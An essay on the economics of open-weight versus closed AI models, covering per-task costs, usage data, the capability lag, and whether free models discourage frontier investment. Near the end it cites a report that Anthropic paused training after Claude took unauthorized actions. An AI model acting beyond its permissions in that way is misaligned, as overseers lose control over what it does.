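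A low token price saves less if a model uses more tokens. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million output tokens to complete the index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, and cost $2.11 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That is more than double K3's cost, although K3.1 Pro's tokens are a third cheaper. Some of the increase probably comes from changes to the index, which had gained longer tasks since July. Speed matters too. Artificial Analysis found that K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task as Fable 5 on one test of long office projects.

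Even cost per task is an incomplete measure, because it includes the tasks the model got wrong. Suppose an open model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a closed one costs $2 and succeeds 80% of the time. If failures are obvious and the customer can try again, each success costs an average of $1 ÷ 0.6 = $1.67 with the open model and $2 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 with the closed one. If a person has to check every answer at $10 a time, each success costs $11 ÷ 0.6 = $18.33 with the open model and $12 ÷ 0.8 = $15 with the closed one. In this example, the closed model is cheaper whenever a check costs more than $2. An hour of a lawyer's or engineer's time costs far more than that, so a customer can sensibly pay double for a model that is right more often.

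Customers who want to run a model on their own machines face a bigger drop in quality. Mozilla found in September that the best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. On the newer version of the index, Qwen 3.8-27B, which people can often run locally, scores 20, while Fable 5.2 scores 65.

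### What customers use

Usage of open models has grown quickly. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China. Chinese models' share of companies' token use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which reports on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. The hosting company Fireworks now processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API processed at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

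These numbers overstate how many customers have left the closed labs. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch between models, so it attracts the customers most likely to switch, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Token counts also favour cheap models, because people give them bulk work they would never have bought at a higher price. A company that starts using DeepSeek to label ten million old emails, for example, adds many tokens to the count without reducing OpenAI's revenue. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion of annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, while open-model usage was also growing quickly.

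Download counts are an even weaker guide. One person may download a model many times, or once and never run it, and a host serving millions of people needs only one copy. Lambert calls the download counts on Hugging Face very noisy but finds that they broadly agree with other measures of adoption over time, especially on the shift from American to Chinese models.

In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But open models reached production, meaning real use in a product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Fewer developers named poor performance as a challenge (17%) than computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) or the difficulty of deployment (23%). So for many companies the obstacle to switching is the work of running a model rather than its ability.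 They can avoid part of that work by paying a host, but then they are paying by the token again.

### Is the gap closing?

Lambert argued in February that open models were in permanent catch-up, with a gap of about six months that was holding steady. He thought a lag of six to nine months was the most likely future. In his view, the closed labs keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and by the time an open model can do them, the best customers have moved on to harder ones. Part of the catch-up comes from distillation, which he expects to help less as labs train models more by trial and error. He also admits that open models have stayed closer than he would have expected, given how much more the top American labs spend. One possible reason is that ability grows roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so each further step takes several times as much computing as the last.

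Lambert expects closed models to have the biggest immediate effects, because those come from the most capable systems. He expects open models to have most of their influence on basic research and on the spread of AI to companies and countries that can't use or afford the best closed ones. Both processes are slow, and neither requires winning customers who want the most capable models. He also sees unmet demand for small, specialised open models that could handle repetitive parts of an agent's work at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, use of open models could grow for years mostly through work that nobody was paying a closed lab to do.

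Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models are catching up with closed ones faster, with the catch-up time halving in each era. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that started each one. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which started the era of reasoning models in September 2024. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which started the era of agents, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the time.

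Open models are reaching old milestones faster, but that doesn't mean they are getting closer to the current best, because the closed labs have also sped up. Anthropic and OpenAI released a model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. The frontier labs put out about two models in 8.5 months at the old pace, and about three in 4.8 months at the new one. By the time K2.6 caught up with Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

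Other evidence for convergence has held up poorly. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not believe this result, and when he repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. After K3 appeared in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to nearly "a matter of weeks". On 3 December, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days.

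The lag probably varies between about two and six months on general measures, with no clear trend towards zero. Lambert's range of six to nine months is longer than these indices show, though it fits the results for cybersecurity and visual reasoning. The general lag could move closer to his range over the next year. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag of Chinese models may grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American labs have strengthened their defences against distillation.

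### Which tasks customers can switch

Programming is the clearest case of close substitution. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Artificial Analysis's own run gave K3.1 Pro 67%. Lambert had expected open models to stay close in programming because there is plenty of public code to learn from and a program can check the answers. These checks also limit the harm that failures do, so customers have less reason to pay for a slightly better model. Routine work in business software looks similar. On a test of multi-step office workflows, K3.1 Pro scored 73% and Opus 5.5 scored 70%.

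Free models are well behind paid ones in scientific computing. Moonshot reports that its K3.1 Pro scored 38% on the science version of Terminal-Bench, compared with 63% for Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra. Free models have also been weak on very long documents. On a test that hides several facts in a text of a million tokens, Mozilla lists 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

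Professional work such as reports, analyses and legal documents falls in between. Artificial Analysis has judges compare two models' work on the same task and turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In September Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points, so judges would prefer its work about 63% of the time. K3.1 Pro later trailed Opus 5.5 by only 20 points, so judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 53% of the time. But mistakes in this kind of work are hard to find, and when K3 didn't give the right answer to a factual question, it gave a wrong one about half the time instead of declining to answer. Moonshot says it has since cut such errors by 65%. Closed providers also tend to include security certification, compliance with health-privacy rules and a promise not to store customers' data, which a hospital or bank would otherwise have to arrange for itself.

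RedMonk suggests looking at when open models became good enough for practical work, however far they trail the frontier. It uses the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a rough standard, and thinks open models reached it in April 2026, or July at the latest. A task that needed a closed model last winter may therefore be worth switching to an open one now. For coding with good tests, office automation and bulk text processing, a free model is already a close substitute for a paid one, and the main obstacles are the effort of setup and, for some buyers, the model's Chinese origin. It is a poor substitute for research at the edge of what models can do, or for work where a person must check every answer and an error costs far more than the tokens.

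## Whether free models discourage investment in the next frontier model

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Dean Ball wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning they tend to slow AI progress, because in the end they "deter further AI capex". Capex is capital spending, which in AI goes mostly on chips and data centres. Ball had helped to write the Trump administration's AI action plan, and by July he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic, compared Ball to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand.

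If Ball is right, free release already slows AI development without a government order or an agreement among labs. When critics pressed him, he accepted that open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones do, but he thought they seriously slowed improvement in the best models. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst who once worked at the Federal Trade Commission, replied that putting AI to use on real problems is also a form of acceleration. The developer Krish Ray thought wide distribution might be the best way to speed up progress. Ball conceded this for the short run but not the long run. Proposals to slow AI mostly concern the best models, so his claim about those is the one to test.

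The claim has four steps. Free models substitute for paid ones, which cuts closed labs' margins. Labs with thinner margins, and their investors, then spend less on the next model, so the frontier advances more slowly. Any one of these steps could fail while the others hold.

### Whether free models take customers or create them

The writer Rohit Krishnan, replying to Ball on X, said the answer depends on whether free models replace the existing market or enlarge it. AT&T's use of open models shows why this is hard to judge from outside. According to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Financial Times report, the company processes 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI work on open models, a share it wants to raise to 70% within a year. If that 40% comes to 18 billion tokens a day, and AT&T would otherwise have bought them all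 from a closed lab at, say, $5 per million, the lab loses about $33 million a year. If AT&T would have bought only a tenth of them, the lab loses about $3 million a year, and the rest is new use that no lab was being paid for.

Vercel, which sells developers access to many models through one gateway, found that open-weight models rose from 7% of its tokens at the end of 2025 to 71% in September 2026. But they accounted for only about 23% of estimated spending, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Developers on Vercel were therefore still spending most of their money on closed models, at an average price per token about eight times that of open ones. Vercel's figures, like OpenRouter's, probably overstate the shift to open models among companies that buy directly from a lab.

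A lab also loses less revenue to free models when it is short of chips. Anthropic could not meet demand in the first half of 2026, so when a customer moved its cheapest work to DeepSeek, Anthropic could sell the same chip time to someone else. A lab would lose more once it had spare capacity, and the labs are buying a lot of capacity.

Free models are partial substitutes for paid ones, and a better free model replaces more paid use. Lambert (2026), in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, thinks the balance between open and closed developers depends mainly on whether users keep paying large margins for the best closed models, and he names coding agents as the first area to show that a huge market will. But coding is also where open models are closest to closed ones, so the labs' most valuable market is one of the most exposed to free competition.

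### Whether substitutes cut margins

Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models cap what the labs can charge even if their market share stays small, because every buyer can point to them when negotiating. In late September, OpenAI and Anthropic launched cheaper versions of their flagship models. Infostart, in its summary, interprets the launches as a sign of an intensifying price war with Chinese rivals.

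Closed rivals cut margins too, though, and did so earlier. The Chinese journalist 心怡 (2026), in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*, gives an example from June 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price and OpenAI cut o3's API price by 80%. No free model was involved. The same article counts 21 changes at the top of LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, in 39 months, so the average leader lasted less than two months. Two of the three cheap models that started July's price war, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and SpaceX's Grok 4.5, were also closed, Big Technology reported at the time. Ball's argument holds only if free models cut margins by more than closed competitors would have anyway, and the difference may be modest.

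Free weights limit prices more durably than a cheap closed model does. Google could raise Gemini's price or withdraw the model, but Moonshot cannot take K3 back, so the cost of hosting K3 limits what anyone can charge for work of that quality. This limit isn't necessarily low. During China's price war in May 2024, DeepSeek charged about a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's price and Baidu made its main models free. The surviving companies then raised prices. Z.ai raised its API prices by 67% to 100% with GLM-5 in February 2026, and K3 launched at the standard price of Claude Sonnet. Free models have become larger and more expensive to run, and a closed lab can charge at least what it costs someone else to run a free model of similar quality.

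A closed lab might also keep its margin by learning from its customers. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares this to search engines, where more searches gave Google better results, which brought it more searches. But the most useful data about how a business uses a model are on that business's own servers, and contracts usually forbid the lab from training on them. Google's lead over Microsoft in search volume was also much larger than the closed labs' lead over open models. Learning from customers may still work in some areas, perhaps including coding.

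### A worked example of the payback period

How much a thinner margin matters depends on how soon it arrives. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion developing a model and can sell it for 12 months. Gross profit, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving customers, is $0.9 billion a month until a free model of equal quality appears and $0.2 billion a month after that. If the free model appears after L months, the lab's profit in billions of dollars is

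0.9 × L + 0.2 × (12 − L) − 5 = 0.7 × L − 2.6

Each extra month of lead is worth $0.7 billion, and the lab breaks even when L is about 3.7 months. The table also includes two versions of Krishnan's point that free models enlarge the market, both of which assume that the lab's own sales rise by half. In one version, the extra demand comes only once an equally good free model is out. In the other, it lasts all year because earlier free models have already drawn in new customers.

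| Months until a free equal appears | Profit, same demand ($bn) | Profit, 50% more demand after the free model appears ($bn) | Profit, 50% more demand all year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.75 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

With a three-month lag, 50% more demand all year turns a loss of $0.5 billion into a profit of $1.75 billion. Extra demand that arrives only with the free model brings in just $0.4 billion of profit, because by then the lab earns very little on each sale. A lab therefore gains much more if free models have already enlarged the market than if the market grows only when a free model cuts the lab's margin.

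These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to one of them. If gross profit fell to $0.5 billion a month instead of $0.2 billion, the lab would make money even if an equally good free model appeared on the first day, because it would earn $6 billion over 12 months. Once the later gross profit exceeds about $0.42 billion a month, the lab makes money whatever the lag. So the size of the fall matters at least as much as its timing, and the Vercel figures suggest that customers still pay closed labs well for part of their work. The example also attributes the whole fall to the free model. If closed rivals would have pushed gross profit down to $0.3 billion a month anyway, the free model caused only the last $0.1 billion of the fall.

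A lab deciding whether to train a new model also has to consider what it would earn without one. I have assumed it would earn nothing, which is about right if customers would soon leave for a rival's newer model. If the old model would keep earning $0.2 billion a month, only the new model's earnings above that amount count toward recovering its cost, and the break-even lag rises to about 7.1 months (5 ÷ 0.7). This would make Ball's worry more serious. Competition from other closed labs makes it less serious, because a lab that doesn't train a new model loses customers to them.

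Ball had used the same reasoning in June about government delay. In the passage Willison quoted, he also wrote that the building boom assumes a more or less global market for American AI, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve the hundred companies a government allows to use it. By this logic, a government order that delays a launch and a free rival that arrives early do similar damage to investment.

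### Rising training costs

Recovering the cost of a frontier model gets harder as training gets more expensive. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario study, assumes that the computing used in a frontier run grows 2.5 times a year while the cost of each unit of computing falls by 25%. The cost of a run then rises by a factor of 2.5 × 0.75, or nearly 1.9, each year, from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030. If a shortage of memory chips holds the yearly fall in hardware cost to 10%, the 2030 cost is $38 billion. The lab in the example above earns only $10.8 billion even without a free rival, so it could not recover $18 billion, and labs need a fast-growing market whether or not anyone gives models away.

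The same study predicts that the cost of matching last year's frontier will fall from tens of millions of dollars towards a few million, because developers can start from an open model and train it further. It compares the resulting market to the one for luxury cars. Frontier models stay better and can stay profitable, but only a minority of customers pay for them, in fields such as new science, regulated high-stakes work and long tasks that demand great reliability. Open models handle routine coding, drafting and retrieval. The frontier market can still be large, but its revenue has to grow as fast as training costs, without money from customers who are satisfied with last year's quality.

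China's price war is one small case of low prices ending a company's frontier training. In January 2025, 01.AI, the start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, gave up pre-training very large models, and its team joined Alibaba's cloud business. The journalist 心怡 explains that big companies sold models for less than it cost start-ups to run them, and could use cheap models to win cloud customers. Low prices concentrated frontier training in fewer Chinese companies but did not stop it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot kept training, and Moonshot went on to produce K3.

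### What economists have found about competition and innovation

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition makes companies innovate more or less, and Ball takes one side. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares a monopolist with a competitive firm considering the same invention. The monopolist already makes a profit that the invention would partly replace, so it gains only the difference. The competitive firm makes almost nothing beforehand, so it gains nearly all of the new profit. This implies that a lab whose current model has a free equivalent has more reason to train a better one than a lab whose current model still earns a large profit.

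Arrow assumed that the inventor could charge for the invention, as with a strong patent. Joseph Schumpeter's older argument, which is closer to Ball's, is that companies need some lasting market power to make a large, risky investment worthwhile. The two arguments are about different profits. Competition before an invention encourages investment by taking away the profit from standing still, while imitation afterwards discourages it by taking away the reward, and a free model can have both effects.

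*How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that predates Ball's claim, formalizes this for AI. It assumes one closed lab and a customer for whom a model that cost x to train is worth f(x) dollars a day. If the best free model cost x and the lab's model cost y, the lab can charge f(y) − f(x), the extra value over the free one. Suppose the lab's current model is worth $80 a day to a customer, its planned successor $100, and the free model $60. The lab earns $20 a day now and would earn $40 with the successor, so the upgrade adds $20. If the free model improves to $70, the lab earns $10 with its current model or $30 with the successor. The upgrade still adds $20, so the lab earns less but has the same incentive to upgrade.

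That changes when the free model becomes better than the lab's current one. If the free model is worth $90, the lab earns nothing without the successor and $10 with it, so the upgrade brings in half as much as before. The post concludes that better open models either leave a lab's incentive to upgrade unchanged or reduce it. The calculation leaves out competition from closed rivals, which is one of the main reasons companies upgrade.

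*Competition and Innovation* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2005) combines both effects in one theory. When companies are evenly matched, tougher competition makes them innovate more, because a company that moves ahead escapes a market where nobody earns much. When one company is far behind, tougher competition discourages it from innovating, because catching up brings so little profit. Across a whole economy, innovation therefore rises with competition at first and then falls. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in the patents of British companies.

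By this account, free models should push the leading labs to invest more when those labs are close to one another, at least while a new model earns a premium before others copy it. They should discourage weaker closed labs that sell only models. But the makers of free models don't fit the theory very well. In the theory, low profits make laggards give up, but Nvidia and Meta don't depend on profits from models, so they can keep releasing them in a market that would have driven out an ordinary competitor. Leaders therefore face rivals that don't drop out, which gives them more reason to keep investing but shortens each lead.

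Formal work on open AI release has mostly studied why companies open their models, and much less how this affects their rivals' budgets. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, describe a race in which each developer cares about its lead over its best competitor. Opening a model brings some progress to its owner, through outside improvements and reputation, and some to everyone else. A developer that is well behind tends to gain by opening, because its release is worth little to the leaders. For example, if the leader is at 100, the laggard is at 80, and a release adds 3 to the laggard and 1 to the leader, the gap shrinks from 20 to 18. But the analysis takes each developer's own progress as given, so it can't be used to predict whether the leader would respond by spending more or less.

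In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) use data from Hugging Face to estimate what openness is worth to model owners. In their preliminary results, short-term benefits cover less than half of the immediate cost of openness. They infer that owners expect a longer-term benefit, because outside developers' work with the current model helps the owner improve the next one. If so, openness is an investment in future models, at least for companies like Meta and Alibaba. The evidence is indirect, since their economic model infers the long-term benefit from choices that look unprofitable at first, and a company that opens its models to sell servers or advertising would look much the same.

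*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) comes closer to Ball's mechanism. In it, an established developer chooses its fee and how open to be while a newcomer prepares a competing model. Openness makes it easier for customers to adapt the developer's model, but can also make the competing model easier to use. In one range of conditions, the established developer limits openness to stop its customer from leaving. Jamison and Yu summarise the concern as rivals benefiting from what an open developer reveals, which may reduce investment. This concern is about what a developer could lose by opening its own model, whereas Ball is worried about what a closed lab loses when somebody else opens theirs. That is harder to model because the closed lab has no say in the decision.

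### Where the money goes instead

Even if margins on models shrink, total spending on AI could grow. Hindustan Times' *Open-weight AI won’t crimp demand for picks and shovels* describes the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use can increase demand so much that total consumption rises. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip company Cerebras, said there was no reason for chip shares to fall when open models come out.

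Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, also replying to Ball, pointed out, however, that cheap tokens raise demand for the computing that answers requests (inference), but perhaps not for the computing that trains new models. This difference is becoming more important. Deloitte forecast that inference would take about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023, according to Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models*. The leading labs, though, still spend more on research and training than on serving customers. A boom in cheap inference could fill data centres without increasing the budget for the next frontier training run.

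Higher demand for inference could even squeeze training budgets. Inference and training need many of the same memory chips, and the scenario study's $38 billion training bill comes from a memory shortage. If free models bring in enough new users to keep memory scarce, everyone training a frontier model pays more for it. But companies can use some of their inference chips for training when demand is slack, so the boom might leave capacity that labs could later rent cheaply. Which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly memory makers can expand.

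In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a reply to Ball, Kristian Stout (2026) compares models to operating systems. He notes that Linux is free, copies many functions of Windows and macOS, and became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. Investment moved to other parts of the industry, such as applications, data and distribution. He also finds Ball's position inconsistent. If customers still pay for frontier abilities, free models are little threat, and if they stop, they have decided that the premium wasn't worth paying.

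The Linux comparison supports Achiam's distinction more than it refutes Ball. It shows that an industry can thrive on top of a free layer, but not that anyone will pay billions to improve that layer, and Ball had already conceded that open models are good for adoption. Companies improve Linux together and gradually, by paying their own programmers to contribute, whereas a frontier training run needs one organisation to commit the whole sum before it knows the result. Companies also fund Linux because they need particular features, and a phone maker benefits from a better Linux even if its rivals do too. The same motive could pay for a shared AI model, but so far the shared models have mostly followed the closed ones.

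Stout's dilemma also has a gap. Customers who switch to a free model are choosing between existing products, not deciding whether anyone should build the next one. If a free model owes part of its quality to distillation, a customer who picks it makes a sensible choice but pays nothing towards the work that made it good. Enough such choices could leave the next model unfunded even though customers would have been glad to buy it. This is the usual argument for patents, and it applies to free models to the extent that they depend on copying. When open developers find their own improvements, closed labs benefit because they can use them too.

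Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, replied that capital spending follows capability, not the reverse. He argued that more money goes into building models as they become able to do new and valuable things, and that a strong free model is one more demonstration of what AI can do. The events of January 2025 fit this view. Cloutier and colleagues recall that AI shares plunged when DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, but that investment in the AI build-out soon recovered. They also say that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the jobs that customers pay closed labs for. R1 was therefore an easier test of Jang's view than the models of 2026. His argument explains well why money came in, but it explains less about who would supply it if the companies that create new capabilities couldn't charge for them.

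### Whether less spending would slow the frontier

If Ball is right that free models cut frontier budgets, the effect on progress depends on whether budgets drop once or stop growing. Under the scenario study's assumption that computing for frontier runs grows 2.5 times a year, a lab that halves its budget once falls about nine months behind schedule and then continues at the old rate. A lab that freezes its budget still gets about a third more computing each year because hardware gets cheaper, but it would take eight years to reach ten times today's computing, instead of two and a half. These figures cover only computing, and better methods would keep improving models in either case.

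Government money might replace the lost profits. Daniel Francis, who runs an AI company that serves police forces and once worked with Ball at the Mercatus Center, shares Ball's worry. Francis (2026) notes that research and training can take more than half of a major lab's computing costs, so a company that hosts a free model and skips those costs has a large advantage. He proposes that the US government guarantee or directly pay for training runs. Commercial models would then mostly stagnate, while the government and its partners kept the strongest ones. In that case free models would move the frontier out of public view more than they would slow it. Ball foresees a related outcome, in which only states pay for frontier models, and he dislikes it.

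Governments may also race for reasons that have nothing to do with sales. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a government that thinks it is too far behind might not compete until an open model brings its researchers near the frontier and makes a large programme seem worthwhile. Open models make closed models easier to train and less profitable to sell, and a government cares more about the first effect. Another commenter pointed out that founders of successful start-ups are unusually confident, so poor returns would take a long time to persuade them to stop, and in the meantime a strong free model would push them to go faster.

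The labs have a similar reason to keep spending. A company that expects its next model to speed up its own research benefits from having the model even if few customers pay for it, and it keeps the gains from four months of faster research even if an equally capable free model comes out after that. Investors must believe in that plan, though, because sales alone would not repay them. If they do, thinner margins will slow the leading labs less than the payback example suggests, and companies with no hope of leading will drop out first.

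### The record since July 2026

The clearest short-term reaction came from investors. In the days after K3's debut, shares in Google's parent company Alphabet fell 10%, and Microsoft and Amazon fell too. Large American companies mentioned open-weight or open-source models six times as often in earnings calls and investor conferences in August and September as a year earlier, according to AlphaSense data cited in Infostart's summary. Buyers and investors were therefore paying attention to free models, but this doesn't show that any lab cancelled a training run.

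Anthropic's finances do not show a collapse. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Ball's argument implies such a slowdown, but one was likely anyway, since few companies of that size more than double in three months. The company also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing, which a lab losing customers to free models would not usually need.

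Spending plans went up. In November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than twice the $417 billion in its October filing, although the two totals may not count the same things. Ball could answer that companies sign these contracts years in advance, so today's commitments reflect what they expected before K3. That is fair, but it means his prediction will take years to test.

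AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn. The Nasdaq dropped 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026), and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the November drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Free models may be part of the worry about returns, but the fall in chip shares doesn't show whether they discourage capital spending. Chip makers would lose if free models do, as Ball thinks, but should gain if free models only move profits from labs to the companies that sell computing. In that case, their shares fell for some other reason, such as the cost of borrowing.

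Bond prices provide a longer record, but not a clearer one. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open. Within 15 trading days on either side of a release, long-term US government bond yields typically fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed models and rose by about the same amount around open ones. One of several explanations he offers is that open models lead companies to borrow to invest, which would go against Ball. In some of his tests, the rise around open releases is harder to distinguish from the general trend, and his results for the shares of AI companies are too noisy to interpret. All the releases he studied came before K3.

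Nobody can isolate the effect of free models from a record like this. July's price war began with both closed and open models. The White House had restricted Anthropic's best models only weeks earlier. OpenAI paused some training in September and Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run in November, both for safety reasons. A dip in frontier training this winter would therefore have an obvious cause other than free models. Every lab also faced K3 at the same time, so there is no comparison group.

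Better evidence would come from the labs' internal data. If Ball is right, a closed model's gross margin should fall more when an equally capable free model appears than when an equally capable closed one does. The fall should be largest in work such as coding, where free models are close substitutes, and small in scientific computing, where they are not. Labs that sell only model access should also cut their training budgets sooner than Google does. Anthropic and OpenAI have the sales data to check the margin predictions, but neither has published it.

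## What a slowdown costs each kind of developer

A closed lab has only a short period in which it can charge more than a free equivalent costs, and a deliberate delay uses up part of it. How much the lab loses depends on who else waits. If it waits alone, closed rivals and free models both gain on it. If all the leading closed labs wait, only developers outside the agreement gain on them. If the open-weight developers wait too, relative positions stay roughly the same. Companies that sell chips or hosting deal with all these developers, so they care most about whether people keep training and running models at all.

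### One closed lab delays alone

In the payback example, each month before an equally good free model appears is worth $0.7 billion to the lab. If the lab postpones its release by six weeks and the free model's release date doesn't change, the lab loses a month and a half of its lead, which costs 1.5 × $0.7 billion = $1.05 billion. If its lead would have been four months, this turns a profit of $0.2 billion into a loss of $0.85 billion, but if its lead would have been 12 months, it still makes a profit of $4.75 billion.

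The result changes if the rival learns by distilling the lab's own model. The rival can't start until the model is on sale, so a six-week delay to the release also delays the rival by six weeks. The lab then earns the same money six weeks later, and loses only interest and the cost of idle chips. Real rivals probably fall in between, so the table includes a case in which the rival is delayed by three weeks. All profits are in billions of dollars.

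| Lead before the delay (months) | No delay | Six-week delay, rival on its own timetable | Six-week delay, rival slips three weeks | Six-week delay, rival slips six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.8 | 4.75 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.85 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.55 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The right-hand column rarely applies to a lab that waits alone. If Anthropic holds back a model, a follower can learn from OpenAI's latest one instead, so the follower is barely delayed. Distillation reduces what a lab loses by waiting only if the other leading labs wait too, or if the lab is so far ahead that nobody else's model is worth copying.

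A close free rival reduces the total premium a lab can lose by waiting, but it also shortens the time the lab can wait before its model stops paying for itself. A lab four months ahead of an equivalent free model has 4 × $0.7 billion = $2.8 billion of premium to lose, compared with $8.4 billion for a lab 12 months ahead. Once the free model has caught up, further waiting costs no more premium. But a lab needs a lead of about 3.7 months to break even, so the first lab can wait only about nine days, while the second can wait more than eight months. For delays of a few weeks, the shortage of time matters more, because both labs lose $0.7 billion a month until their leads run out.

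The example leaves out closed rivals, which may be the bigger worry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs competing for a commercial prize during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the main version of the model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If one of three evenly matched labs arrives six weeks late, its chance of winning falls from 33% to 31%, which would reduce its expected winnings from a $100 billion prize by about $2.5 billion. Gan chose the 1.08 figure, rather than measuring it, so that the labs in the model would put half their computing into research, as an outside scenario assumes.

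Restraint by one lab doesn't slow the others much either. In Gan's main version, a small slowdown by one of three labs leaves the other two at the same pace, and a large one makes them slow only part of the way. In June, Anthropic called a worldwide slowdown probably good but warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*.

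If only one lab delays a model, an open-weight follower gains a little, because it has one fewer new paid model to compete with and can still learn from the others. Chip sellers are barely affected, because the delaying lab has already signed its contracts and, if it is short of capacity, can use the spare chips to serve customers. Safety work also needs chips. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors.

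### The delays of 2026

OpenAI gave that estimate in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its 18 August announcement that it had slowed the scaling of its models. Its reasons were July's break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error phase of training, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

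Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company disclosed on 1 September that it had paused riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing new features. In Fortune's (2026) view, the two companies were competing to look the more careful while trying not to slow so much that customers left for a stronger rival.

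OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the slowdown, and gave a limited group of customers access first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run so far. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its closed rivals and the open-weight developers. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the slower pace came from the pause.

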